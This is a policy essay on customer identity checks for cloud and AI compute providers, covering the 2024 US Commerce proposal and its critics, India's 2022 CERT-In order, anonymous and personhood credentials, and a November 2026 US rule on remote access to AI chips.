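A campaigner in a country that jails its critics might rent a small American server to run a website or help others get around censorship. Under the proposal, the provider would have had to collect the campaigner's name and address and keep a record of every login. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which mostly represents small and medium-sized hosting firms, warned that people under repressive governments would suffer most. As foreigners, they would certainly face the checks, and a provider that couldn't verify their identities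 might have to turn them away. CDT also worried about American journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad.

Resellers would add to the danger, because a reseller in the campaigner's own country would have to keep a similar file, and the local government might be able to demand it. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) raises this risk. The association, a trade group whose members include major cloud companies, also expected other governments to copy the rule and use it against dissidents, journalists and human rights workers.

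American law protects some anonymous speech. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped the state from obtaining the names of the civil rights organisation's members, who had faced threats and lost jobs when their membership became known. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But these cases don't settle whether cloud customers can be made to identify themselves, because a customer who gives her name to a hosting company can still publish anonymously. The Court also held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the people most at risk under the proposal have the weakest legal claim.

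Some supporters of identity checks accepted that anonymity has value. In the 2021 round, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* described anonymity as "just one value among many", which governments must weigh against law enforcement and national security. The centre recommended minimal checks at first, followed by an obligation to verify customers again later.

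The simplest way to protect dissidents is to exempt small customers from identity checks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition suggested exempting cheap, mass-market services for individuals and small businesses. This would cover nearly every dissident, but also most hackers, because they rent the same servers.

Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, proposed limiting the checks to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting allies. Either change would spare many Europeans, but people in China or Iran often have the most to fear from being identified.

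A rule for giant training runs would largely avoid this problem, because dissidents don't rent tens of thousands of chips.

### Sorting foreigners from Americans

Providers would have had to check Americans too, to tell them apart from foreigners. According to CDT, Americans could have used a passport or green card, and possibly a birth certificate, but not a driver's licence, because foreign visitors can get one. A cautious provider would therefore have asked its American customers for passports.

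Libertarian critics made the same complaint. The Consumer Choice Center, a free-market consumer group, predicted in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the rule would bring bank-style checks to ordinary Americans who host their own photos or run a Bitcoin node.

NSTAC, a committee of industry executives that advises the president on telecommunications security, had already looked for a better way to sort customers. It found none that was both quick and accurate, according to its report *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). It also warned that extra checks on foreigners would give hackers more reason to pose as Americans.

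CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition also argued that the 1977 emergency-powers law, which is limited to foreign interests, did not let the department make providers collect information about dealings between Americans.

One reply is that providers already hold their customers' billing data, so they would be collecting little more. However, a billing address doesn't reveal nationality, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition said its members' systems could not check identity documents or compare a passport photograph with a live face. It proposed letting providers treat a customer as American if the sign-up came from an American internet address, the billing address was American, or the customer certified being American.

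This would have spared Americans from sending in their passports, but a hacker could pass the first test by using a proxy server and the last by lying. The department had to choose between a lenient check that hackers could easily pass and a strict one that burdened everyone.

The heavy check would also have cost more than the department expected. The department had allowed 20 minutes and $39 per customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which global banks took 31 to 210 days to complete a single review and spent between $500 and $4,500 on it. The coalition added that a small hosting firm might need a year of engineering work and over $1 million to set up its checks.

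The bank figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who rents one server. They come from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and a global bank's clients often have complicated ownership. But even $39 is a lot for a customer who pays $5 a month. For a $350 million training run, a $4,500 review would add about 0.001% to the cost.

A rule for giant training runs could cover every customer above the threshold, so that providers would not have to sort customers by nationality. California's SB 1047 would have done this. A federal version would probably require a new law.

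### Stolen identity records

A provider that keeps identity documents gives thieves a reason to attack it. CDT pointed out that the rule would make providers attractive targets for some of the attacks it aimed to prevent. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, was particularly concerned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) about scans of paper documents, which a thief can reuse to impersonate the owner.

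Hosting companies have lost such records before. In September 2021, hackers released data from Epik, an American web host and domain registrar with many far-right customers. The data included about 15 million email addresses, along with names, home addresses, phone numbers and purchases. Some customers had paid Epik to keep their names off the public register of domain owners. The files also included many people who had never been customers, whose details Epik had copied from public records.

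Epik collected most of this for its own business. A breach at Discord, a chat service, more closely resembles what the proposal might have led to. In October 2025 the company disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside support firm. Users had supplied the documents in connection with age checks.

The usual answer is to collect less data and delete it sooner. CDT wanted providers to destroy copies of identity documents promptly after confirming that a customer was American, and to keep fewer details about foreigners, and for less than the proposed two years. This is feasible, since American banks must record how they verified a customer but don't have to keep a copy of the passport.

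Audits and investigations also create pressure to keep records. CDT expected many companies to keep copies as evidence for auditors unless the rule told them not to. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned about dangerous AI, asked for stricter auditing in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024). It wanted each provider to submit a small random sample of real cases every year, because the department would otherwise see the providers' written procedures but not whether anyone followed them. Investigators want old records because some attacks remain hidden for years.

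A rule for very large training runs would put far fewer people at risk, but the records could be a more valuable target. A foreign spy might prefer a dozen of the proposed AI reports, which would detail developers' security, to the addresses of a million bloggers. The government would also hold copies, so the risk would remain even if the provider deleted its own.

### New purposes for the same records

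Critics also feared that officials would find other uses for identity records. Officials have already used bank identity rules for immigration enforcement. Interested groups began asking for wider uses of the proposed cloud rules before the department had adopted any.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that many commenters in the 2021 consultation wanted a rule that would help police obtain the names of domain owners. EU privacy law had made those names harder to get. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, favoured a definition broad enough to cover domain registration, online advertising and payment processors. The studios wanted to find pirates. TorrentFreak's *Research Center* noted that copyright holders had been calling for stricter identity rules for years.

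The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, also wanted providers to report foreign customers who bought cloud resources that could help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It identified a second emergency declaration that would give the department authority to require this. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a plan that starts from weak competition among cloud companies, also includes identity checks. These aims may all be worthwhile, but each would give officials another reason to look at the same customer records.

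The exemption for companies with good security programmes rewarded voluntary help to investigators. The Consumer Choice Center feared that this would encourage companies to hand over more than the law required.

Lawmakers could limit this by writing the purpose and the compute threshold into a statute. The department had instead planned to define the reportable AI models in later notices. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that doing so without public comment was illegal, because the notices would create new duties rather than explain existing ones. SB 1047 put its threshold in the text of the bill, but would have let a state agency change the compute figure from 2027.

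There is a good reason to allow changes to a compute threshold. In their comment, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen (2024) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, supported such a threshold and thought officials would have to keep revising it as AI developed. A legislature could let an agency raise the threshold on its own but require a vote to lower it. That would protect smaller customers, but it would make lowering the threshold slower if dangerous models became cheap to train.

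This objection applies fully to a rule that starts with giant training runs. Once cloud companies have staff and systems for checking a dozen customers, a government can much more easily extend the checks to a thousand. Finney's expectation that governments would exempt themselves from privacy laws is also relevant.

### Reports without a subpoena

The most precise legal objection concerned the AI training report. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) argued that a 1986 law already forbade what the department wanted cloud companies to do. Salgado had directed Google's work on law enforcement requests, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies.

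The Stored Communications Act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network, a description that closely fits cloud companies. Such companies may not give the government a customer's records unless officials have a subpoena, court order or warrant, the customer consents, or another narrow exception applies. The proposal would have made cloud companies send the government a customer's name, address and payment details even when none of these conditions was met.

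The department could not easily use the emergency it had cited to get around the 1986 law. CDT explained that the law's exception for emergencies requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The department was relying on general powers from 1977, and courts normally give priority to a later and more specific law. Salgado and Litt noted that the proposal did not mention the conflict.

The Consumer Choice Center went further and said that reports without a court order or suspicion of a crime would violate the Constitution. The third-party doctrine makes that argument harder to win, but the 1986 law gives cloud customers protection that the Supreme Court declined to give bank customers.

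Even a rule that covered only the largest training runs would have this problem if it required automatic reports. The problem would not affect identity checks whose results stay with the provider, and CDT accepted that the proposal's record-keeping duties were compatible with the Act. Congress could create an exception for large training runs, or officials could use subpoenas when they had grounds to investigate. But officials need to know whom to ask about before they can use a subpoena, and Egan and Heim wanted reports partly because officials might not know.

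### False names and stolen accounts

ITIF argued that the hackers the government most wanted to find would try hardest to get round the checks. They could pay with stolen cards, hide behind shell companies, or buy accounts that someone else had already verified. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" in stolen cloud logins, many for accounts their owners no longer use. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), the institute also expected hackers to recruit Americans to sign up for them, and thought that state hackers would find identity checks "a mere inconvenience".

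Some hackers don't need to open accounts of their own. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, took over poorly protected routers and other devices and used them to hide its attacks. It also used legitimate users' logins and kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

NSTAC concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce the abuse of American servers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, CCIA, ITIF and Voci all relied on its report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. The committee's members came from an industry that would have paid for the checks. NSTAC also said that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the policy options, so its conclusion rested on the judgement of experienced people.

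Supporters replied that a check can help even if many people lie. Feldgoise and Dohmen called customer identification an important first step but admitted that it would not prevent every attack. Suppose a hacker opens twenty accounts under different stolen names but pays for them all from the same cryptocurrency wallet. The names don't help investigators, but the payment records link the accounts. The hacker must also find a new identity whenever a provider closes an account, which takes time and money.

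This view gained official support in CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), which nine agencies from six countries published together. "Bulletproof" hosts are companies that knowingly rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. They often rent their equipment from legitimate providers. The agencies advised internet service providers to collect and vet the identities of prospective customers. For example, a provider might ask for a one-cent payment to confirm a bank account, or require the customer to send a verification code, because bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and email addresses that can receive messages but not send them.

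Amazon's cloud company contributed to this guidance, so at least one large provider was willing to be associated with it. But the agencies gave no figures on how well such checks work, and their advice was voluntary and aimed mainly at criminal resellers. The guidance is therefore modest evidence for checking businesses that rent equipment in bulk, and weaker evidence for checking every blogger.

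A false identity is less useful to someone who wants to train a very large model, because a stolen card won't cover a $350 million bill and the provider will want to meet the people who signed the contract. A government could still pay for a respectable front company, and a developer could stay just below the threshold or divide the work among providers.

The provider also has to know what the customer is doing. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said its members could not monitor this and asked that they be allowed to rely on the customer's word. Heim and colleagues were more hopeful that providers could recognise training from chip use and network traffic, but a hosting firm with a small staff would find that difficult.

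On the AI report, Feldgoise and Dohmen asked why the department wanted to monitor training at all if its concern was hacking. Criminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download, so they didn't need to train their own model. The researchers suggested that monitoring how people used models might target hacking more directly, if it was technically possible. A rule for giant training runs is harder to evade than the broad rule, but its supporters need a better reason than ordinary cybercrime.

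### Customers who go elsewhere

Internet Infrastructure Coalition members feared losing customers who disliked the checks, especially companies that would have to reveal their owners. A German company, for example, could rent its servers from a European provider instead. The members also argued that security would suffer if customers moved to providers with weaker protection or closer ties to other governments.

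European customers already had doubts about American cloud companies. A 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, lets American investigators use legal process to obtain data that these companies store abroad. ITIF expected EU regulators to oppose the identity rule and France to use it as another argument for excluding American providers from sensitive work. Voci feared that the rule could damage an agreement letting companies send personal data from the EU to the United States.

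The commenters had a commercial reason to stress this danger, and they offered no estimate of how many customers would leave. Moving a company's software to another cloud is slow and expensive, so many existing customers would probably have stayed. New customers could have chosen a foreign provider more easily.

The obvious remedy is for other countries to adopt similar rules. Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended that the department start with identity checks, work with allies on matching ones, and postpone the AI report until allies had agreed to complementary systems. Otherwise, foreign developers, including honest ones, might leave US providers to keep their plans from the US government.

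CTA (2024), the trade association for consumer technology companies, also thought the AI report could undermine international work on common standards.

Customers planning giant training runs have stronger reasons to leave American cloud providers, because their plans are valuable trade secrets, but they have fewer alternatives. Five American companies control most of the world's AI compute, so a developer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips at once can't easily find them elsewhere. Chips would be easier to find abroad if other countries built more large data centres, and strict American rules would give those countries another reason to do so.

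### India's order of April 2022

India had already tried a broad rule when the department made its proposal. On 28 April 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, ordered data centres, cloud companies, firms that rent out virtual servers, and VPN companies to record:

- the customer's verified name, address and contact numbers;
- the ownership pattern of the customer;
- the dates of the service and the customer's purpose in hiring it;
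- the internet addresses the customer received or used;
- the email address, internet address and time of registration.

Companies had to keep these details for at least five years after the customer left. Violating the order could lead to a fine or up to a year in prison. The order set no minimum size and applied to both Indian and foreign customers, so providers did not have to work out who was a citizen.

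Companies that run virtual private networks (VPNs) objected most strongly. A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through the company's server, so websites receive the server's address instead of the user's. Many of these companies promise not to keep records of what their customers do, and some had designed their systems so that they couldn't keep such records.

In May 2022 CERT-In said that the duty to keep customer records applied to VPN services sold to the public, but not to VPNs that businesses run for their own staff. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said that VPN companies unwilling to follow the rules were free to leave India. CERT-In later gave providers until 25 September to set up their checks.

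In response to the order, ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN withdrew their Indian servers in June, and Proton VPN followed in September. Indians could still subscribe, and customers who wanted to appear to be in India could use servers with Indian internet addresses in countries such as Singapore. The government therefore did not get the customer records it wanted from these companies.

The big cloud companies stayed in India, and in May 2023 Amazon's cloud division announced plans to invest another $12.7 billion there by 2030. This suggests that identity rules are much more likely to drive away companies that sell privacy than companies that sell computing. The Indian example is less reassuring for American providers, because a German business could have avoided the American proposal by changing provider, while an Indian business that needs servers nearby can't avoid India's order that way.

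SnTHostings, a small Indian hosting company, challenged the order in the Delhi High Court with support from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group. The company argued that CERT-In had exceeded its legal powers and that the order violated customers' privacy. India's Supreme Court had recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017 and said that any interference with it must be proportionate. In September 2022 the High Court asked the government to respond.

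There appears to be no public count of the investigations in which the customer records helped. CERT-In handled about 1.4 million cyber incidents in each of 2021 and 2022, 1.6 million in 2023 and 2 million in 2024. These figures can't show whether the records deterred anyone, because the same order required organisations to report incidents within six hours, which would raise the count even if attacks stayed the same. In November 2023 the government exempted CERT-In from most requests under India's freedom of information law, which made it harder to find out whether the records helped.

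The order was still in force in 2025 despite the legal challenge. By early January that year, Apple and Google had removed several VPN apps, including Cloudflare's widely used 1.1.1.1, from their Indian stores after the Home Ministry intervened. Companies that had moved their servers abroad to avoid the order still depended on those stores to reach new Indian customers.

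## Proving a customer is eligible without revealing a name

Most objections to identity checks in the cloud concern what happens to customers' names once a provider has them. An anonymous credential would let a customer prove cryptographically that it meets a condition, such as being a licensed company, without telling the provider who it is.

### Chaum's envelopes with windows

In 1985 Chaum proposed that people use a different pseudonym with every organisation, so that nobody could match one organisation's records with another's. But organisations often rely on information from each other. A landlord may want a bank to confirm that a tenant is creditworthy, and under Chaum's plan the landlord and the bank would know her by different pseudonyms.

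He explained his solution using carbon-lined envelopes again, this time with windows. Alice writes all her pseudonyms on one slip and seals it in an envelope whose window shows only the pseudonym she uses with the bank. The bank stamps a repeating pattern across the whole envelope, and the carbon copies it onto the slip. Alice then moves the slip to a new envelope, whose window shows only the pseudonym she uses with the landlord and the bit of pattern beside it. The landlord recognises the bank's stamp but can't see the pseudonym she uses with the bank.

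Alice could cheat by filling in several slips. Chaum therefore wanted an "is-a-person" organisation to sign one slip per person, perhaps after comparing a thumbprint with those on file. The organisation would hold everyone's thumbprints but could not link them to anything people did with their slips.

### Credentials that work more than once

Earlier practical systems had a drawback. Anyone who wanted to use a credential several times without linking the uses had to get a fresh signature for each one. In 2001 Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, removed this limit. A modern credential of this kind works as follows:

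1. Alice shows an issuer her documents. Her computer also generates a secret number, which the issuer never sees.
2. The issuer checks the documents once. It then signs a set of facts about her, called attributes, together with a disguised form of her secret.
3. When a company asks whether she meets some condition, her computer proves that she holds a valid signature on attributes that meet it.
4. The company, acting as verifier, checks the proof with the issuer's public key. It learns only that the statement is true, and the issuer plays no part.

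In the 2001 design, the issuer's public key includes the numbers n, a, b and d. Alice has two secrets, x and s, and the issuer sees only aˣ × bˢ. It picks a prime number e and calculates c so that

cᵉ = aˣ × bˢ × d (modulo n)

As with ecash, only someone who knows the prime factors of n can do this. Alice would hand over a coin to spend it, but she keeps the signature and proves that she knows numbers that fit the equation. She can do so as often as she likes, and nobody can link the proofs. The issuer can also put an attribute into e, for example by using one range of primes for credentials that expire in 2026 and another for 2027. Nethermind's *Work of Camenisch and Lysyanskaya on Anonymous Credentials* summarises a later scheme in which the issuer can sign values without seeing them.

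A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a toy version, Alice's secret is 7, and she has published 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. With numbers of realistic length, nobody could work out the secret from the published number.

1. Alice picks a random number, 5, and sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, 3.
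3. Alice answers 5 + 3 × 7 = 26.
4. The verifier compares 2²⁶ with 9 × 13³. Both leave 16, so the proof is good.

The two sides match because 2²⁶ is 2⁵ × (2⁷)³. An impostor could prepare an answer to one guessed challenge, but would fail if the verifier chose another. The verifier can't work out the 7 from the 26 without knowing the 5, which would be a very large number in a real system.

Alice must not use the 5 twice. If she did and the next challenge was 4, she would answer 33, and subtracting her earlier answer, 26, would give her secret, 7. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya used this weakness to make single-use credentials. Using one twice exposes the user, as it does with the offline coins of Chaum, Fiat and Naor.

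### What a cloud provider could check

A business register, or a bank that had already checked a company's papers, could issue it a credential to show to cloud providers.

| Possible duty of the provider | Could an anonymous credential meet it? |
|---|---|
| Refuse customers on a sanctions list | Yes, if the issuer keeps checking the list |
| Accept only residents of permitted countries | Yes |
| Accept only licensed companies | Yes, if the credential lapses when the licence does |
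| Tell Americans from foreigners | Yes |
| Refuse companies with owners from certain countries | Yes, if the issuer has checked the owners |
| Record the customer's name and address | No |
| Name the customer to investigators later | No, unless someone holds a key to the name |

The sanctions list changes, so a credential issued on Monday doesn't show whether the Treasury added the customer's name on Tuesday. The issuer could make credentials that last only a day, and the customer's software could fetch a new one each morning. The issuer would know that the customer was still active, but not which providers it used.

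A credential would also help sort foreigners from Americans. An American could prove her status without sending a passport scan to every web host, so the hosts would have no scans for thieves to steal.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security left some room for such methods in its 2024 proposal, asking about privacy-enhancing checks and whether to accept digital identification. But the rule as drafted would still have required providers to keep names and addresses for investigators, so a credential that proved only eligibility would not have satisfied it.

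Customers can still reveal who they are in other ways. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out in July 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs don't stop a website from asking for more information than it needs or from recording a visitor's internet address. Customers also have to pay the cloud provider, and using their own credit card identifies them.

A company might also lend its credential to a banned customer. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed two deterrents. Lending one credential could let the borrower use all the lender's other credentials, or it could reveal a valuable outside secret, such as the key to a bank account. Either deterrent might well stop an ordinary business, but a front company set up to lend its credential would have little to lose.

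### Adding up a customer's computing

A compute threshold is harder to check because a developer can split its computing among providers. If it uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of 20 providers, its total reaches the 10²⁶ threshold, but each provider sees only 5% of that. On Heim and Egan's 2023 assumptions, each provider's share is about 3.5 million chip-hours, worth some $17 million.

Providers that know their customers' names can compare lists, as Egan and Heim suggested, but anonymous credentials would leave them with no names to compare. If the proofs were completely unlinkable, a developer could even open 20 accounts with the same provider without the provider being able to tell that they belonged to one customer.

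One remedy is to give each customer one pseudonym for a fixed period, such as a year. The customer's software would calculate it from the customer's secret and a public number for that year. In the toy arithmetic, if the public number for 2026 is 2, a customer whose secret is 7 has the pseudonym 13 everywhere. If the number for 2027 is 3, the same customer's pseudonym changes to 2, because 3⁷ = 2,187 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the pseudonym comes from the secret in the credential, so the customer can't invent another.

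Each provider would report its customers' pseudonyms and usage to a shared register that held no names. The register would add up customer 13's usage to get 20 × 5 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁶ FLOP. It could alert providers as the total rose, and they could require the customer to identify itself before going over the threshold.

The drawback is that the customer becomes pseudonymous instead of untraceable. For a year, the register could show which providers customer 13 used, how heavily and when. If one provider learned the customer's name from an invoice, it could link that name to the whole record. A competitor might also learn from the register how far a training run had progressed. Storing only running totals would reduce these risks, but customers would have to trust the register's operator to delete the rest.

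Shorter periods would protect privacy better but make the rule easier to evade. Even with yearly pseudonyms, a developer could use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December and the same again in January, for a total of 1.8 × 10²⁶, without reaching the threshold in either year. Chaum also wanted people to change pseudonyms about once a year and carry over essential information as credentials. The rule could likewise require a developer to prove, under its new pseudonym, that it had used little compute in the last months of the old year.

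Chaum's paper also described a credit clearinghouse that gave each person a limited number of credentials, each good for up to $100 of credit at a shop. The clearinghouse could not tell which shops the person chose. A compute regulator could adapt this by giving each customer 100 single-use tokens a year, each good for 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer in the example would use five at each provider and then have none left. Nobody could link its purchases, but to get more tokens it would have to return to the issuer, which knows its identity. The obvious weakness is that companies could sell their spare tokens.

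Both methods fail if one developer can get many credentials. A thumbprint can help limit each person to one credential, but one person can set up 20 companies, each with its own pseudonym or tokens. The issuer would have to find the beneficial owners and treat companies under the same control as one customer. Anonymous credentials would therefore move the hardest part of KYC from the provider to the issuer. Fewer organisations would hold customer files, but each would hold more of them.

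### Who could hold a key to the names

Investigators will still sometimes want a name. Under identity escrow, a third party holds a key that can reveal it in agreed circumstances. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya called this party a revocation manager and described how escrow could work for a single transaction.

The customer and the provider first agree on a text that sets out when the manager may reveal the customer's identity, for instance if a court finds that the account took part in an attack. The customer encrypts her identity with the manager's public key, in a way that ties it to this text. She also proves to the provider that the encrypted identity is hers, but the provider can't read it. If the provider later asks for the name, the manager decrypts it only after checking that the condition has been met. Customers could also opt out of this arrangement, though a law could forbid providers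 to accept those who do.

A court, a regulator or the issuer could hold the key. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya noted that several parties could share the job, so that customers wouldn't have to trust any one of them. For example, five bodies might each hold a share of the key, and it would take any three of them to recover a name. If a Norwegian company used an American server, the two countries would also have to agree on whose court order counted.

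Critics of escrow object that someone will abuse the key. It can reveal every name in the system, so spies would try to steal it and governments would be tempted to widen the conditions for using it. The cypherpunks fought a similar plan in 1993, when the US government promoted the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, and few people bought the phones.

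Outsiders have also exploited access built for the police. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Credential issuers are another weak point. In a 2026 article on age checks, EFF warned that authoritarian governments could press an issuer to withdraw someone's credential, which would cut that person off from every service that required it.

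Escrow is clearly worse for privacy than a credential with no key, but this objection is weaker when the alternative is ordinary KYC. There, the provider's staff can look up a customer's name without asking a court or anyone else, and a thief who copies the file gets the names too. With escrow, the thief would get only encrypted identities. Splitting the key among several people would still do little to protect a dissident whose own government appointed them all.

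### The European wallet

Anonymous credentials first reached a mass market in computer security chips, while credentials for people have taken longer. A chip can use an anonymous credential to prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is.

EU countries must offer their residents a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is an optional app for storing documents such as identity cards and driving licences and for proving facts about the holder. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the deadline. Romania had launched its ROWallet by then, according to Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, now expects the wallet in the first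 half of 2027. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements in December.

The wallet lets people share one fact from a document and hide the rest, but that doesn't make them anonymous. The document's digital signature is unique, so two websites that receive the same signature can tell they have the same visitor. Issuing many single-use copies of a document reduces the problem, though an issuer that worked with the websites could still trace the visitor. In June 2024 a group of cryptographers that included Camenisch and Lysyanskaya urged the EU to use anonymous credentials instead.

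An EU age-checking app, which is due to become part of the wallet, shows that a product can fall far short of what the mathematics allows. EFF reported that the app's zero-knowledge features worked only in a closed demonstration version, not in the public one. A security researcher also wrote a browser extension that made the system accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly.

The AVP Association, which represents age-verification companies, replied that the implementation was at fault and that independent audits could catch such errors. The reply is fair as far as the cryptography goes, but users have to rely on the app they are given, and few can check whether it works as promised.

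### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood credentials* (August 2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a credential that shows only that its holder is human. They feared that AI systems would soon run huge numbers of convincing fake accounts, and that websites would respond by demanding everyone's legal identity. The group came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, and included Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, so at least one AI safety researcher backed a scheme descended from Chaum's work.

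An issuer would give each person at most one credential, much like Chaum's "is-a-person" organisation. A government might issue one to everybody with a tax number. The holder would use a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody could link these pseudonyms even if the services and the issuer worked together. A service could still limit each person to one account and keep out someone it had banned. The scheme assumes that AI can't pass for a person face to face and can't break the cryptography. The second assumption is no longer safe to make about every system in use.

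The scheme would suit small cloud customers well. A provider could offer one free trial per person, and a banned hacker could not return under another stolen name without obtaining someone else's credential. The student in Lisbon could host her blog without showing a passport. But the scheme could not be used to add up a customer's compute across providers, because it is designed to prevent them from recognising a customer they share.

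The surveillance researcher Chris Gilliard, quoted in Futurism, objected that such schemes expect society to adapt to problems that AI companies have caused, when the companies could do more to release safe products. Participants in a user study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), worried that a central issuer would have too much power. Adler and colleagues had noted that having several issuers would reduce this risk, but someone would then have to stop people from collecting a credential from each.

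No large compute provider appears to accept an anonymous credential in place of a customer's name. The closest example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has handled some AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices since 2024. Each request carries a single-use token with a blind signature, so Apple can tell that the request is valid without linking it to a user. But users can only send requests to Apple's AI models and can't run their own software, so the service doesn't test anonymous credentials for customers who rent servers.

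## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

In November 2026 the US government used export controls to make companies check some of the customers who rent large amounts of computing power. It did not advance the 2024 proposal. The government wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not buy.

### Renting chips that a company could not buy

By 2026, companies headquartered in China and their foreign subsidiaries needed a US licence to buy advanced AI chips. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent them to a Chinese company, whose engineers could then use them over the internet.

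This was legal because renting did not count as exporting. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. Sending a chip abroad or letting someone abroad download controlled software was an export, but letting them send work to a remote machine and receive the results was not.

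The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that the chip controls were meant to stop. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that the US had blacklisted, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a more recent New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

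Physical smuggling was the other way to get around the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, and their estimate rests partly on private sources. They also cited trade statistics showing servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia to China at $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that suggests AI hardware.

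### The diffusion rule, the warning signs and the January 2026 licences

The Biden administration tried to control chips almost everywhere. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers with different licensing rules, and it also controlled exports of some AI models' weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, judged that the rule took only limited steps towards restricting cloud access.

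Nvidia and other companies criticized the rule, and many governments disliked being in the second tier. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) quotes BIS as saying that the rule would have "stifled American innovation". But BIS did not formally remove the rule for another eighteen months, and meanwhile companies could not be sure which parts still mattered.

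BIS published three guidance documents at the same time. Kharon, a firm that sells sanctions research, saw them as a narrower effort aimed at China. One listed warning signs for sellers that a buyer might pass chips on, such as refusing to say who would use them or having a data centre without enough power to run them. In another, BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence. The third dealt with AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. The guidance did not affect most commercial renting.

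In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would decide licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips case by case, instead of presuming that they should refuse them. Exporters could get a licence only if there were enough of the chips for American buyers and an independent laboratory in the US had tested them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also lists know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions. The chip rules therefore now included customer checks, but only for companies that wanted this kind of licence.

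The Institute for Security and Technology complained that selling H200s to China made the overall policy ambiguous. Oddly, an American exporter could apply for a licence to ship H200s to Shanghai ten months before the government restricted renting them out in Kuala Lumpur. One explanation is that licensing lets officials refuse a sale or set conditions, whereas they had no say over the rentals.

### When a supplier needs a licence

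BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it became binding before the public could comment. Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before over a relationship with someone who used to be an executive at Megaspeed. Officials in Washington suspect that Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, passed Nvidia chips on to others. Huang has since returned as chief executive.

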